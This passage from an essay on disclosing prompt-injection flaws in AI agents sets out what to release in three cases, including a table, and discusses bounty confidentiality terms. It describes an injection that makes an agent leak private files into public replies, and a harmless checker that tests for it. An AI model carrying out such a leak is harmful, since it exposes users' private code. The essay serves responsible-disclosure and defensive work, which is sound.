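Attackers don't always need the published text of an attack. Madhavapeddy cites a 2026 flaw in marimo, a programming tool. The first recorded attack came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a demonstration. Researchers can still avoid making attacks easier, and none of Rehberger's reasons requires publishing an attack that readers can copy. A video or edited log showing a private file appearing in a public reply would make most of the same points.

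### What to release in three cases

It helps to decide separately about disclosing the harm, the affected versions, the mitigation, the attack text and the tools, meaning any programs that carry out the attack or generate new versions of it. The table covers three situations that the tester of the bug-report agent might face.

| | Fixed software flaw | Unfixed flaw that a setting can block | Weakness shared by all models |
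|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Publish with the fix | Publish at the deadline, or sooner if the vendor refuses to act | Publish on a fixed date, after warning the developers |
| Affected versions | All affected versions and the first safe one | The versions and settings tested, with a clear statement that no version is safe by default | The models and products tested, with dates and success rates |
| Mitigation | Update, and replace any exposed passwords or keys | The exact setting, what it disables and how to check it | Fewer permissions, and approval for the most harmful actions |
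| Attack text | Withhold for about 30 days | Withhold until users have a fix | Describe the type of attack, and give the text only to developers and trusted researchers |
| Tools | Release a harmless checker at once, and an attack tool no sooner than the text | Release only a harmless checker | Share attack generators privately |

In the first case, the harness vendor has released a version that blocks public replies from any run that has opened private files. Hiding the harm or the cause would achieve nothing, because a skilled attacker can learn both from the patch. Withholding the text for a month stops only people who would copy it, but users lose very little, since they need only the version number. Telling users plainly to update now is the best answer to Silvanovich's worry about false secrecy.

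Some defenders need more than a version number. Project Zero notes that demonstration code helps them check a fix and detect attacks. For an agent, a harmless checker can do much of this. It could put a marker string in an invented private file, ask the agent to repeat the marker in a test reply, and then report whether the harness blocked the reply. The tester should delay publishing the checker if another vendor's product has the same flaw and no fix, as GitHub Copilot did when the news of Plugin4Shell came out.

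In the second case, the vendor hasn't fixed the harness, but the company can block the leak by switching to a token that can't read private code. The third premise of the argument for deadlines is true here, because users can protect themselves within minutes. An attacker who reads the advice to switch tokens will guess that agents with broader tokens leak private code. But the attacker still has to find wording that triggers the leak, and no wording will leak private code from a company that has switched its token.

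A 30-day window seems reasonable for this case, with earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor declines to fix it. When a vendor says it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the finding as an ordinary bug that people can discuss freely. This rule makes sense for agents too, since vendors often reply that the behaviour is intended. A vendor that has told Tenable or anyone else that a finding is not a vulnerability has a weak case for keeping the harm and the mitigation secret, but publishing the attack text could still hurt users who had no say in the vendor's decision.

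The third case is a new style of injection that works on every model the tester tries. A complete fix may never come, so the publication date can't depend on one. Developers can still use the time before publication to train their models against the attack. A delay of sixty or ninety days would be easier to justify here than in the other cases, because retraining takes time and users can do less to protect themselves. Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each of them separately. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that model developers need a way to warn one another about serious risks.

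Bargury's argument is strongest in this case. To decide how much access to give an agent, users need to know that the weakness exists, how often attacks that use it succeed, and that no update will remove it. They don't need the text of the attack. Publishing that text can be dangerous even if the newest models resist it, because attacks that beat a strong model tend to work on weaker ones, and many products still run weaker models.

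Withholding the text makes the finding harder to check, so a vendor could dismiss it or a careless researcher could exaggerate it. A partial remedy is to publish a hash of the full report on the day it is privately disclosed, as Anthropic does for the flaws it finds. The hash reveals nothing useful by itself, but once the report is published, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed on that date and hasn't changed since. The hash can't show that the attack worked, so the tester should also give the text to at least one independent researcher, who can repeat the runs and publish the success rate.

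### Commercial interests and confidentiality terms

People who publish flaws usually have something to gain. Open Source Security discusses five motives for security research: protecting people, solving puzzles, prestige, profit, and protest or patriotism. Researchers who want prestige have a reason to call their findings critical, while those who want a bounty have a reason to accept whatever severity the company prefers, because the company decides whether to pay them.

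Many firms that publish flaws in agents also sell protection against them, including AIR and Bargury's company. AI developers have a commercial interest too. Anthropic's count of 5,087 reported flaws is also advertising for its models, and the company offers maintainers free scans with them. These interests don't make the findings false, but they can lead publishers to choose a dramatic name, claim to be first, or pick a date that suits a conference more than users. Readers should give more weight to the affected versions, the number of attempts and the vendor's reply than to the headline.

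Vendors have the opposite interest and can write it into their terms. OpenAI expects reports to stay confidential until it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation", and will then work with the researcher on a disclosure date. This is an ordinary request for a fixable software flaw, but for an attack that no model fully resists, the condition might never be met, or might be met whenever OpenAI decides its mitigation is sufficient. Red Hat, by comparison, doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement.

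Sending a report through a bounty programme may mean accepting its terms, so a tester should read them before submitting anything. The first message should give the planned publication date. In its policy, Anthropic asks for any plans to publish, but its promise not to sue covers only reports that are unconditional and free of threats, so it is safer to state the date as a plan and never link it to payment.

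The tester should also ask, in writing, whether the confidentiality terms still apply if the vendor closes the report as intended behaviour. If the vendor says they do, the tester may have to choose between the bounty and the right to warn users. That choice is much easier to make before sending the details.
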